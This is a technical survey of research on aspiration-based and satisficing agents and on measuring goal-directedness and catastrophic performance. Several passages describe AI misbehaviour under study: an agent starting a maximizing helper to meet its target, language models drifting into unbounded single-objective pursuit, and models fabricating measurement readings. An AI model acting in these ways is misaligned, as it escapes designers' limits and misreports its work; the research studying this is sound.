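A satisficer accepts anything above its threshold, including the most extreme option available. In 2023 Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his intern Clément Dumas began designing agents that fail if they get too much as well as too little. In *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* they compared three agents that pick apples. A maximizer picks as many as it can, a satisficer picks at least a certain number, and their own agent picks that number on average. They call this target an aspiration, and it can be a number or a range. The SatisfIA project, which continued this work, gives the example of an AI that manages the climate and must keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP.

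In *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024), Heitzig and his colleagues doubted that anyone could write down a utility function that would be safe to maximize, so they ruled out maximizing any function of the state of the world. They defined a maximizer by how it works, as an agent that runs a procedure to find a function's maximum, because every agent would count as a maximizer if judged by behaviour alone.

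### Passing the target down

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* explains the simplest version with a shopping trip. A household robot can walk to the market, where it buys one or two packs of three apples. It can also take a bus, which reaches the market before closing time two times out of three, or stay at home. Its target is an average of 2.5 apples.

The robot first works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest average it could still reach after each first step. It then moves the target into each of these ranges, changing it as little as possible:

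| First step | Lowest average | Highest average | Target after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Next it picks one step whose new target is at most 2.5 and one whose new target is at least 2.5, then chooses between them with probabilities that make the average target 2.5. If the two steps are staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys one pack, for an average of 2.5 apples.

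If it picks the bus instead, it doesn't need to mix, but it has to allow for the chance of arriving late. The bus can yield an average of 2 to 4 apples, and the target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way along that range. At the market the robot can get between 3 and 6 apples, so its new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. To meet it, the robot buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs otherwise. The overall average is $\frac23\cdot3.75=2.5$.

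In general, let $e$ be the target after the robot has chosen action $a$ in state $s$. Let $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ be the ends of the action's range, and $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ the ends of the range in the next state $s'$. The rule is

$$\lambda=\frac{e-Q_{\min}(s,a)}{Q_{\max}(s,a)-Q_{\min}(s,a)},\qquad e(s')=V_{\min}(s')+\lambda\,\big[V_{\max}(s')-V_{\min}(s')\big].$$

The proof depends on the agent using the same $\lambda$ for every possible next state. The average over those states, including whatever the agent gains on the way, is then $Q_{\min}+\lambda(Q_{\max}-Q_{\min})$, which is $e$ again. Since this holds at the last step, it holds at the one before, and so on back to the start. The agent therefore meets any attainable target exactly, on average, if its model of the world is correct and the task is finite and never returns to an earlier state.

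The method doesn't always keep the agent away from extremes. When the target lies outside an action's range, the algorithm moves the target to the nearest end of that range, and an agent that takes that action then behaves like a pure minimizer or maximizer until the task is over. An alternative rule rescales the target to each action's range, but this makes results more erratic. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and aims for one apple in total. Under the original rule, it gets exactly one. With rescaling, it buys an apple with probability one half each day, so half the time it ends up with none or two.

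### Several targets at once

Many tasks involve more than one quantity. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the example of buying a total of ten apples and oranges for at most one euro each. The target is now a region in a space with one dimension per quantity, and the agent's average outcome must fall inside it.

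The set of attainable averages can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm replaces it with a simpler shape inside it. For $d$ quantities, this shape has $d+1$ corners, so it is a triangle for two quantities and a tetrahedron for three. Each corner is the average result of one policy. Dima and colleagues call these policies "reference policies", but they only mark out part of the attainable set, and none of them represents unoptimized behaviour.

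The paper proved that the agent meets its target if the region overlaps this figure. Preparation time is proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. The time per step is proportional to the number of actions and, when the target region is itself a simple figure of this kind, grows at most about as the fourth power of $d$, the number of quantities. The paper could not prove how long the search for suitable corner policies takes, so it simulated the search 1,000 times for each value of $d$ from one to eight, in random worlds with ten time steps. The search needed fewer than $2d+1$ attempts on average, which is fewer than 17 when $d$ is eight.

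### Learning to hit a target

These algorithms plan with a known model of the world. Dumas and Heitzig had started with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. They first used the same $\lambda$ at every step, so that 0 meant always minimizing and 1 always maximizing.

Designers can adjust $\lambda$, but the same value has different effects in different tasks. If actions affect only the immediate reward, the average total reward rises linearly with $\lambda$. In one small example where actions also affect what happens next, the total is $20\lambda^2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ yields 5 out of a possible 20. The relationship also looked quadratic in a simulated boat race.

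They then gave the agent a target for the whole task. The simplest method is to subtract each reward from the target and aim for the remainder, but the agent may overshoot and be unable to correct it. In their example, the target is 10, and a first action leads to an irreversible total of 15 half the time and to 10 the other half, so the average is 12.5. Rescaling the target, as the planning algorithm does, avoids this in theory, but subtraction was more stable in the experiments. An agent that rescales its target needs accurate estimates of how good the actions are, while a maximizer only needs to learn which action is best.

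In a task of choosing repeatedly among slot machines, the early estimates were too low, so the program began each round with the highest-paying choices. Later in training it learned to compensate by avoiding reward toward the end of the round, which brought its average near the target. With separately trained estimates and a million training steps instead of 100,000, rescaling matched subtraction on the slot machines and in the boat race, but rescaling still did poorly on a third task, an empty grid.

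### Position between the worst and the best

Applied to a whole task, $\lambda$ is the position of an agent's expected result between the worst and the best it could bring about. With eight plans worth 1 to 8, a target of 6 has the position $(6-1)/(8-1)=5/7$, or about 0.71. This is the same 0-to-1 scale that met five of the six requirements of 2023 without a reference distribution, except that its ends are now results the agent can attain. A disaster the agent cannot cause therefore no longer affects the position. Listing plan 1 as 57 plans that differ only in folder colour doesn't change it either.

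Adding a real extreme option does change the position. If the agent gains a ninth plan worth 1,001, the position of a result of 6 drops from 0.71 to 0.005. A designer who limits the position to $5/7$ allows an average of 6 at first, but about 715 once the ninth plan is available. The limit loosens as the system becomes more powerful, when designers would want it to hold.

Position also isn't quite the same as optimization strength. An agent at 0 is minimizing, which can take as much optimization as maximizing. One could instead measure the position's distance from the middle, and *webppl-agents-satisfia*, a code library from the SatisfIA project, includes a penalty for departing from 0.5 at each step. But an agent would also get the middle by tossing a fair coin to choose between its best and worst policies, so using the middle as the zero point introduces a kind of reference. That reference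 may not resemble unoptimized behaviour. If plan 8 scores 1 and all the others score 0, an agent has to choose plan 8 half the time to stay in the middle, four times as often as under the uniform reference.

Finding the range also requires a lot of optimization, because the agent has to work out how to maximize and how to minimize before it can aim for a value in between. Heitzig and his colleagues suggested that two more moderate policies could mark the ends of the range instead. That would help avoid extreme actions, but someone would have to choose the two policies, and a value's position in the range would depend on that choice.

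### Many ways to average 6

A target does not specify how an agent should reach it. The easiest way to hit any attainable target is to toss a suitably weighted coin once and then either maximize or minimize throughout. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* uses this method to prove that every target in the range is attainable, but warns that it would be catastrophic for safety. For example, an AI tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

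With the eight plans, an agent can average 6 by always choosing plan 6, or by choosing plan 8 with probability $5/7$ and plan 1 with probability $2/7$. The table adds the policy that averages 6 while staying as close as possible to the uniform reference. All three have the same position:

| Policy | Variance of the score | Distance from uniform reference | Expected harm if plan 8 has a hidden cost of 64 | Expected harm if plan 6 has it |
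|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plan 6 | 0 | 3 bits | 0 | 64 |
| Plan 8 or plan 1 | 10 | 2.1 bits | 46 | 0 |
| Closest to the reference | 3.9 | 0.3 bits | 19 | 10 |

An agent that aims for a target value can usually reach it in many ways, so it needs a further rule to choose among policies. The SatisfIA team regards this freedom as the main advantage of its approach, because the agent can look for a safe policy, whereas a maximizer has few ways to reach its goal.

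Preferring low variance selects plan 6 and needs no reference. It works well if the danger lies in the extremes, but it is the worst of the three policies if the danger lies in plan 6 itself. Staying close to the reference limits the harm in both cases, as far as the reference can be trusted. The team has proposed several other criteria, most of which involve some comparison or weighting:

| Criterion | What it discourages | What it relies on |
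|---|---|---|
| Variance | Totals that scatter around the average | The chosen score |
| Power | States that leave a wide range of totals attainable | The chosen score and its unit |
| Disordering potential | States from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable | How finely one divides actions and states |
| Distance from a default policy | Behaviour unlike, for example, what people do | A reference policy |
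| Distance from the initial state | Ending up with a world unlike the present one | The initial state, and a measure of distance |

Disordering potential is the greatest entropy, or unpredictability, that the agent could give to future events if it tried. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of possible futures. The eight plans give 3 bits, but counting 57 folder colours for plan 1 as separate futures raises this to 6 bits. The criterion uses no reference policy, but it shares a weakness with Yudkowsky's counting, because the result depends on how finely the futures are divided.

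None of the criteria in the table gives a special role to doing nothing. The team did express interest in attainable utility preservation, an impact measure by Alex Turner. Adopting it in its usual form would introduce a baseline, because it compares each action with doing nothing.

Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these criteria outright, since that would give the agent a new objective to exploit. They suggest choosing each action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta L(a)}$, where $L$ combines the criteria and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers lower values. A KL penalty with a uniform reference over the candidate actions produces the same formula. They also consider random choice itself a safety measure, by analogy with quantilizers, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Both ideas therefore depend on how someone lists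 the actions, as any uniform reference does.

The criteria can also fail at their stated purpose. Suppose an agent has seven days to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. One rule meant to prevent extreme actions keeps the remaining target near the middle of what the agent could still attain. Under this rule, the agent picks six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and then stops. Under a rule that favors small changes from day to day, the agent does nothing for four days, then picks two, six and six on the last three. Both rules look only one step ahead, and both lead the agent to pick the maximum of six apples on two days. The team concluded that it needed criteria that account for later actions.

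### Would it build a maximizer?

A target doesn't make an agent reflectively stable. Suppose the agent would get 1 by doing nothing and could start a helper that always achieves 8. Starting the helper with probability $5/7$ then meets a target of 6 in expectation. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* acknowledges that an agent might outsource maximization to others, and says that forbidding this is beyond the project's scope for now.

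The theorem about successors applies here too, if the agent chooses only by the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose a retiring agent aims for a score of 6, and its successor will face one of two equally likely situations. In the first, only a 5 is available. In the second, the successor can get 6 or 7. A successor that also aims for 6 would average 5.5, while one that takes the 7 would average 6, so the agent appoints the one that takes the 7. Heitzig's algorithm does something similar within a single task, because it would hand down targets of 5 and 7. This is sensible planning, but it means the agent doesn't always prefer a successor with its own target.

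Dima and colleagues suggest that a complex system could split a task into subtasks and give each one its own target. Helpers could then be as mild as the agent that uses them, though the target itself doesn't require this. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, which argues for a related design, answers the objection about helpers by holding the main agent responsible for whatever they do. It adds that a properly built helper would also have several limited goals. Designers could require this, but they would still need a way to enforce it.

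A target can also be too large. A critic of the project pointed out that an AI asked to make a few trillion paperclips could still come into deadly conflict with people who wanted to stop it. The reply was that a system should reject such tasks, and that aspirations may be necessary for a safe design but aren't sufficient.

### Homeostatic goals

Living things keep many quantities, such as body temperature and blood sugar, within limits. A homeostatic goal likewise sets a target for the actual value of a quantity, so both too much and too little are bad. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* recommends giving an AI several such goals, and develops ideas from blog posts published in 2017 and 2018.

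An agent that targets an actual value treats the coin toss between plans 1 and 8 differently from one that targets an average. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance from 6. Plan 6 then has no penalty, while the coin toss has an average penalty of $\frac57\cdot4+\frac27\cdot25=10$, so the homeostatic agent chooses plan 6. But if it minimizes its expected penalty, it is again a maximizer, with a utility function that peaks at 6. Like the AI that paints one car pink, it may spend any amount of effort on making success slightly more certain. An agent that aims only for an average of 6 has no such reason to keep checking, but it may choose the coin toss.

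Writing a target into an AI's instructions doesn't ensure that the AI will aim for it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on simplified tasks that required holding quantities at a target or balancing several objectives. Over long runs, the models occasionally switched to pursuing a single objective without limit, according to *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a proposal for follow-up research. This fits the SatisfIA team's assumption that designers must program the decision rule directly instead of letting it emerge from training, but most current systems don't work that way.

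Language models can also apply thresholds while generating an answer. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) maximizes a main objective and only requires secondary ones, such as harmlessness, to reach a set level. On a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0, about 90% of the answers that scored above −12, two-thirds of the way up, were harmless. This figure comes from one scoring model and typical answers, so it is weak evidence about answers a system finds by searching hard for flaws in the score.

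The right level also depends on which options exist. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied a program that repeatedly chooses among slot machines and values each one by

$$\text{share of past trials}\times(\text{average reward}-\text{target}).$$

Once a machine meets the target, the program tends to stay with it. If the target is higher than any machine can reach, machines with few trials look least bad, so the program never stops exploring. If the target lies between the best machine and the second best, only the best is good enough, so satisficing becomes the same as optimizing. For the eight plans, a target of 7.5 would have this effect. Depending on the target, the program can therefore do anything from stopping early to fully optimizing, and choosing a good target requires knowing roughly what is attainable. In simulations with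 an unattainable target, adjusting the target as evidence came in reduced the losses.

Heitzig's later work no longer avoids maximization altogether. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that "softly" maximizes people's long-term ability to achieve their goals, with extra weight on avoiding inequality and risk. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the idea for a robot that has no external reward and uses a model of how people would act for each goal they might have. Soft maximization makes better actions more likely without always choosing the best. If the probabilities depend only on how well each action scores, soft maximization again assumes a uniform reference over the list of actions.

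## 2024 to 2026: random and uninformed behaviour as the zero point

Many of the designs so far use a uniform distribution over actions only because there is no better option. A stronger justification would be that it represents ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal has no reason to expect one action more than another, and an agent that knows nothing about the world has no reason to prefer one. From 2024 on, researchers tried to define a zero point using both kinds of ignorance.

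### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with a goal when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a policy's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a utility function $U$.

Knowing the goal doesn't tell us how competent the agent is. They therefore considered every expected utility that some policy can reach, and for each one took the most random policy that reaches it. The principle of maximum entropy recommends this choice because it adds the fewest further assumptions. If $\mathcal M_U$ is the resulting set of policies, the score of an observed policy $\pi$ is

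$$\max_{\pi'\in\mathcal M_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log_2\pi'(D)-\log_2\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]\ \text{bits},$$

where the sum covers the agent's decisions $D$, $n_D$ is the number of options at each, and $\pi'$ may depend on what the agent sees. The first logarithm is high when $\pi'$ gives a high probability to what the agent actually does. The second is the score of uniform guessing.

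Their example is a mouse that can see whether a piece of cheese lies to its left or its right. It gets utility 1 if it walks to the cheese and −1 if it walks away. Suppose it walks to the cheese 80% of the time. Each policy in $\mathcal M_U$ does so with some fixed probability, and the one that predicts this mouse best uses 80% too. The score is

$$0.8\log_2 0.8+0.2\log_2 0.2-\log_2\tfrac12\approx-0.72+1=0.28\ \text{bits}.$$

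A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 1 bit, while one that always turns left scores 0. The second mouse's behaviour is perfectly regular, but it scores 0 because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict which way the mouse will turn.

The unit of utility does not affect measured goal-directedness. If we used a single predictor of fixed sharpness, doubling the utilities would raise its expected success rate from 88% to 98%, and a successful mouse would look more goal-directed even though only the unit had changed. Taking the best predictor from the whole set avoids this, because a predictor half as sharp makes the same predictions from the doubled utilities.

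For a single choice, the best predictor has the same expected utility as the observed policy. The score then equals the smallest KL divergence from uniform behaviour at which any policy does as well. This is Garrabrant's measure of 2023 with the direction swapped and a uniform reference distribution over actions, so always picking plan 7 of the eight scores about 1 bit and always picking plan 8 scores 3. The score still depends on how someone lists the actions:

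| Behaviour | Eight plans | Plan 1 listed in 57 folder colours |
|---|---|---|
| Always plan 8 | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| Always plan 4 | 0.03 bits | 1.06 bits |
| Always plan 1, in a random colour | 3 bits | 0.17 bits |

On the longer list, uniform guessing picks plan 1 about 89% of the time, so always choosing it differs little from guessing. The order of the last two rows reverses. MacDermott and colleagues mention an optional correction that makes the measure negative for a policy that does worse than random, so that perfect failure no longer counts the same as perfect success. With that correction, even the sign for plan 4 would change between the lists, because plan 4 scores 4, which is below the short list's average of 4.5 and above the long list's average of 1.4.

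They tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to walk along a cliff to a goal while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. As they replaced more of an optimal policy's moves with random ones, its score fell toward zero. In another test, they enlarged the goal from one square to four, and optimal policies scored lower because success is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for the goal when many policies do well.

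In both tests they also had a program search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour. With the larger goals, the score for that function stayed high. The optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so their behaviour looked strongly directed at those squares in particular. How hard an agent seems to be trying therefore depends on how narrowly one describes its goal.

This freedom makes the measure useless when taken to the extreme. If the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, the problem Kosoy's penalty on complicated goals was meant to solve. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues expected little insight from measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs. They also warned that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different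 first move leads them to spend their time in different places. The calculation requires running policies in the environment and may be too slow for large ones.

### Comparing a policy with random policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute that doesn't require a named goal. They compared two ways a policy might have arisen. One is to draw a reward function at random and take a policy that is nearly optimal for it, and the other is to draw a policy at random. Their measure is the ratio of the probabilities:

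$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that $\pi$ came from a random reward, if both origins were equally likely beforehand. A program trained to tell the two kinds of policy apart can estimate $p$. If the estimate is 0.8, the ratio is 4, or 2 bits.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among eight plans, and the rewards are random and favour none of them. Each plan is then best one time in eight, which is as often as a random policy picks it, so $G=1$ for every plan and the measure does not distinguish between them. Differences appear only when an early choice affects what the agent can do later. In 10,000 random worlds with ten states each, where the agent could always stay put, the most useful clue for telling optimal policies from random ones was whether the policy stayed put. Random policies did so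 more often, while optimal ones moved to states with more ways onward.

Xu and Rivera then tried a related comparison on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on mathematics problems with feedback on every token and others with feedback on a single random token. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from their internal activations, and it could still do so for copies trained on a different set of problems. Copies with feedback on ten tokens fell in between. This shows that a model's activations reflect how sparse its training feedback was. The experiment doesn't test whether models trained with sparse feedback pursue goals more strongly.

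### Tests on language models

A poor result may mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing each model with what its own abilities would allow:

$$\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of the model's abilities}-\text{random result}}.$$

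This is one of the measures that remained after the 2023 proof, the share of the largest possible gain, except that the maximum is now what this particular system could achieve. It would give a low score to a chess program that lets a child win, which a plain measure of capability can't do.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which it could first measure any number of times with a noisy instrument. The researchers also tested each model's ability to measure by having it estimate the height of a single block as a separate task. In March and April 2025 they tested eight models, most of them released in 2024. Most fell short of their own abilities, largely because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Telling the models to try harder helped only somewhat. Models that reason at length before acting were hard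 to test because they often made up the instrument's readings.

The random result in this task is the height of a tower built from two randomly chosen blocks. An agent that issued random commands, let alone random text, would seldom build one. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm high, so a random pair averages 16 cm. If a model's measuring skill would let it average 17.8 cm and it averages 17 cm, its score is $1/1.8\approx0.56$. If "no effort" instead means building nothing, its score is $17/17.8\approx0.96$. Both zero points are reasonable, but the model appears to use about half its ability under the first and nearly all of it under the second.

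In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used optimal rather than random behaviour as the reference point. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, walk to a goal in grids of different sizes and measured the share of its moves that were optimal. The share fell as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But when the researchers left a useless key in a grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistakes there were steps toward the key.

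Measuring from the optimum avoids having to define "no optimization", but it doesn't distinguish weak effort from weak ability. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activations. They recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This evidence can show that a mistake came from a wrong belief about where the goal was, but it doesn't provide a scale for optimization strength.

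### Whether the scale is a matter of fact

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, denied that any such scale could be objective. In one of their examples, the mouse's maze contains no cheese, so wandering is as good a way to get cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores zero on any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard replied that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. For measuring optimization strength, a score of zero for every behaviour seems right, because nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese.

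Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win by a certain margin may play identically for most of a match, and one can always add another condition to the goal. The same difficulty arose in the cliff experiment. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Any system with outputs fits some goal, even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, and they give maximum entropy as an example. They consider the choice of principle arbitrary, along with the choices of where the system ends and what counts as adapting. Their argument is philosophical, and they give no formal proof.

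The argument shows that somebody has to choose, but not that the choices are equally good or that they often change the result. It is also a weaker objection to a safety measure than to a general theory of agency. Engineers who want to know how strongly a system is optimizing a particular proxy have already chosen the goal and identified the program, but they still lack a neutral list of actions.

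### A policy without information

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) bases a zero point on the agent's ignorance instead of the observer's. It calls a policy uninformed if it has zero mutual information with both the environment and the true reward. Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one uncertain thing by observing another. The paper's standard example is an untrained neural network with random settings. A robot controlled by this network will probably fall over and lie there, doing neither good nor harm.

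From this they derived two values. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best expected true reward that any uninformed policy achieves:

$$V_0=\sup_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{true reward of }\pi\big].$$

The expectation averages over a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments and true rewards. The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the value achieved by a highly capable agent with an uninformed *goal*. This agent knows the environment perfectly and maximizes a reward function chosen without information about what people want. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between the two values.

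Their main theorem concerns how much the designers must tell a fully capable agent to keep it above the threshold. If $\hat r$ is the proxy and $r^*$ the true reward, then under certain conditions

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{coin}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{coin}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

The left side is the information that the proxy contains about the true reward. "Coin($p$)" is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the uninformed goal. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is an upper limit on the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

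A toy case in the paper shows where the bound comes from. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and 1% are safe. Each outcome has a one in 1,000 chance of being attainable, and 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes. Someone who blindly picks policy number 17 gets a safe outcome with probability 0.9, so $V_0=0.9$. An agent that maximizes an arbitrary proxy gets whichever attainable outcome scores highest, which is safe only 1% of the time.

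Now suppose the designers want at least 80% safety from the maximizing agent. They have to write the proxy before they know which outcomes will be attainable. We can imagine sorting all outcomes into 1,000 groups, of which only one will turn out to be attainable. The top-scoring outcome must be safe in most of the groups, because any of them could be the one that counts. Raising the chance of safety from 1% to 80% takes at least

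$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.01}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.99}\approx4.6\ \text{bits}$$

per group on average, or about 4,600 bits in all. If each outcome is attainable only once in a billion cases, the requirement grows to about 575 megabytes.

The theorem doesn't prove that uninformed behaviour is safer than competent pursuit of the wrong goal. In the toy case the 90% and the 1% are assumptions, and they are compatible only because the lists of policies and outcomes are infinite. The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting similar outcomes share a reward, and argue that the bound stays large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. But if the groups of similar outcomes are so broad that a capable agent can nearly always reach some member of each, the factor of 1,000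 shrinks toward 1, and the designers may need to supply only a few bits.

### The Goldilocks theorem

If a safe proxy needs too many bits, designers can limit how hard the agent optimizes a poor one. Marklund and colleagues took the set of *best* uninformed policies, those that achieve $V_0$, and let $P_0$ be the uniform distribution over that set. An agent under pressure $\lambda$ then chooses the distribution over policies

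$$\hat P_\lambda=\arg\max_P\ \Big(\lambda\sum_\pi P(\pi)\,\hat J(\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)\Big),$$

where $\hat J(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward of $\pi$. This is the ordinary KL penalty with $P_0$ as the reference distribution.

Their "Goldilocks' Law" states that for any limit on information, however tight, there is a proxy within that limit and a pressure above zero at which the agent does better than $V_0$, provided the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. At zero pressure the agent gets $V_0$. As pressure rises from zero, the agent's true reward increases at a rate proportional to the average variance of true reward among the best uninformed policies. That variance is positive, so the agent does better than $V_0$ when the pressure is small enough.

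Suppose one of two such policies is worth 1 and the other 0, and nobody knows which is which, so $V_0=0.5$. Let the proxy be one-tenth of the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. It contains only about 0.004 bits of information about which policy is better, yet an agent that follows it raises the average true reward from 0.5 toward 0.53 as the pressure increases.

In this example more pressure never does harm, because of a limit on the theorem. Any policy outside the set of best uninformed policies has zero probability under $P_0$, so choosing it would make the divergence infinite, and the agent stays within the set at any finite pressure. A rise followed by a catastrophic fall requires a set that also contains the dangerous policies. That can happen if the prior favours no policy over another, which is the kind of case the paper is meant to cover. The theorem also doesn't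 establish how much pressure is best, or whether an actual proxy, with errors that aren't just noise, would help at all.

Which behaviour counts as zero pressure depends on the prior. If the eight plans are treated as policies and the prior makes them all equally good on average, $P_0$ is uniform over all eight, and always choosing plan 8 is 3 bits away. If plans 7 and 8 are tied and slightly better on average than the rest, $P_0$ is uniform over those two, and the distance falls to 1 bit. If plan 8 is better on average than every other plan by any margin, the distance is zero. An arbitrarily small change in the prior can therefore move the policy of always choosing plan 8, the best-scoring plan, from the maximum distance to zero.

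Requiring zero information doesn't determine the zero point by itself, because every fixed policy meets that condition. "Always choose plan 8" reveals nothing about the world if nobody consulted the world in choosing it. The condition concerns where a policy came from, and the prior determines which uninformed policies are best. A prior that already reflects a good deal of knowledge can make the best uninformed policy highly effective. If nothing is uncertain, no policy can have any information to reveal, so the best uninformed policy is the best policy overall. "No information" therefore means no information beyond what the prior contains.

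### The world without the agent

In November, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replaced both values. The upper one is now the baseline value, $V^\emptyset$, which is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is the orthogonal value, $V^\perp$, the expected true reward of a course of events that is statistically independent of what the designer wants and whose probability distribution has the shortest description. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

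$$V\ \le\ \eta\,V^\perp+(1-\eta)\,V^\emptyset .$$

A robot that knocks over a vase ends up slightly below the baseline, so its degree is close to 0. A degree of 1 means the agent has undone everything that made the world better suited to people than a random or blank one.

The paper calculates both values for a 48-by-48 grid of squares where people have been gradually moving toward a spot they like. Because the designer's prior treats all squares alike, any course of events unrelated to people's wishes is worth 0 on average. The baseline is about 7.8, with 4.1 from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the further progress they would make. An agent that achieved 3.9 would be halfway from the baseline to full catastrophe.

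In this grid it doesn't matter which unrelated course of events has the shortest description, but it does in the paper's other example, a city in the video game Minecraft. A program of 12 symbols can describe a world in which every block is random, and another short program can describe a world made entirely of air. Neither contains a city. A program of 12 symbols or fewer presumably couldn't describe a city the designer would hate, so the orthogonal value is bad but not the worst possible.

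Description length depends on the choice of programming language, as the universal prior does. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct a language in which the best possible city has the shortest program. They regard such languages as pathological, expect all common ones to agree, and leave open whether there is a deeper reason why simple worlds should be bad. Common languages plausibly agree here because the definition only has to distinguish a city from rubble, but a limit of 3 bits on an agent's behaviour would need much closer agreement.

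They explicitly abandoned the earlier lower value. An unrelated goal yields a catastrophe only if an agent pursuing it would wreck the world, which depends on the environment, and they called a definition that relies on such facts "problematic". They also rejected random action as a reference value. Random action usually does little, but in some environments it could change the world drastically, much as a car with random controls does more damage than a parked one. This undermines the March paper's assumption that ignorance makes behaviour harmless. The March paper had described $V_0$ both as the value of an untrained network's behaviour and as the value of the world before any AI was deployed. The new baseline keeps only the second description.

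Altair got stuck in 2012 on the idea of a world without the optimizer. That idea works better here because engineers know what it means not to deploy a program. But the paper takes the course of events without the agent as given, although someone has to forecast it. If a rival company would deploy a similar system the following week, including that system in the forecast could lower the baseline and make the first company's agent look harmless.

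The definition also still depends on a prior, which Marklund and colleagues now explicitly assign to the designer. If the prior belonged to the agent, it would be part of what is being evaluated. It covers both ignorance of the facts and what they call specification uncertainty. For example, a designer may know what a good city looks like but not which program would describe it. The definition uses the designer's uncertainty before they start working on that description.

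The November definition no longer measures optimization and has no equivalent of $\lambda$. An agent that optimizes ruthlessly but happens to leave people better off scores above the baseline, while an agent that breaks something through clumsiness scores below it. The revised zero point is easier to interpret because it is a point on a scale of harm.

### How much ignorance settles

"No information about the world" is a more principled zero point than a distribution that is simply picked. It gives a reason to count some behaviour as unoptimized, and it rules out references that already include a lot of skill, such as a model of expert behaviour. Other recent work does not try to derive the starting point. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) takes an initial distribution over states as an input and defines optimizing power by a number $k$ that is zero when that distribution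 stays unchanged.

But ignorance doesn't determine a unique distribution. Maximum entropy requires a list of actions and, for continuous actions, a choice of units, as with the cube that scores 1 bit by side length and 3 by volume. Zero mutual information requires a prior and a way to weight the policies that tie. The untrained network depends on engineers' choices of architecture and the range of its random settings, which make some behaviours far more likely than others.

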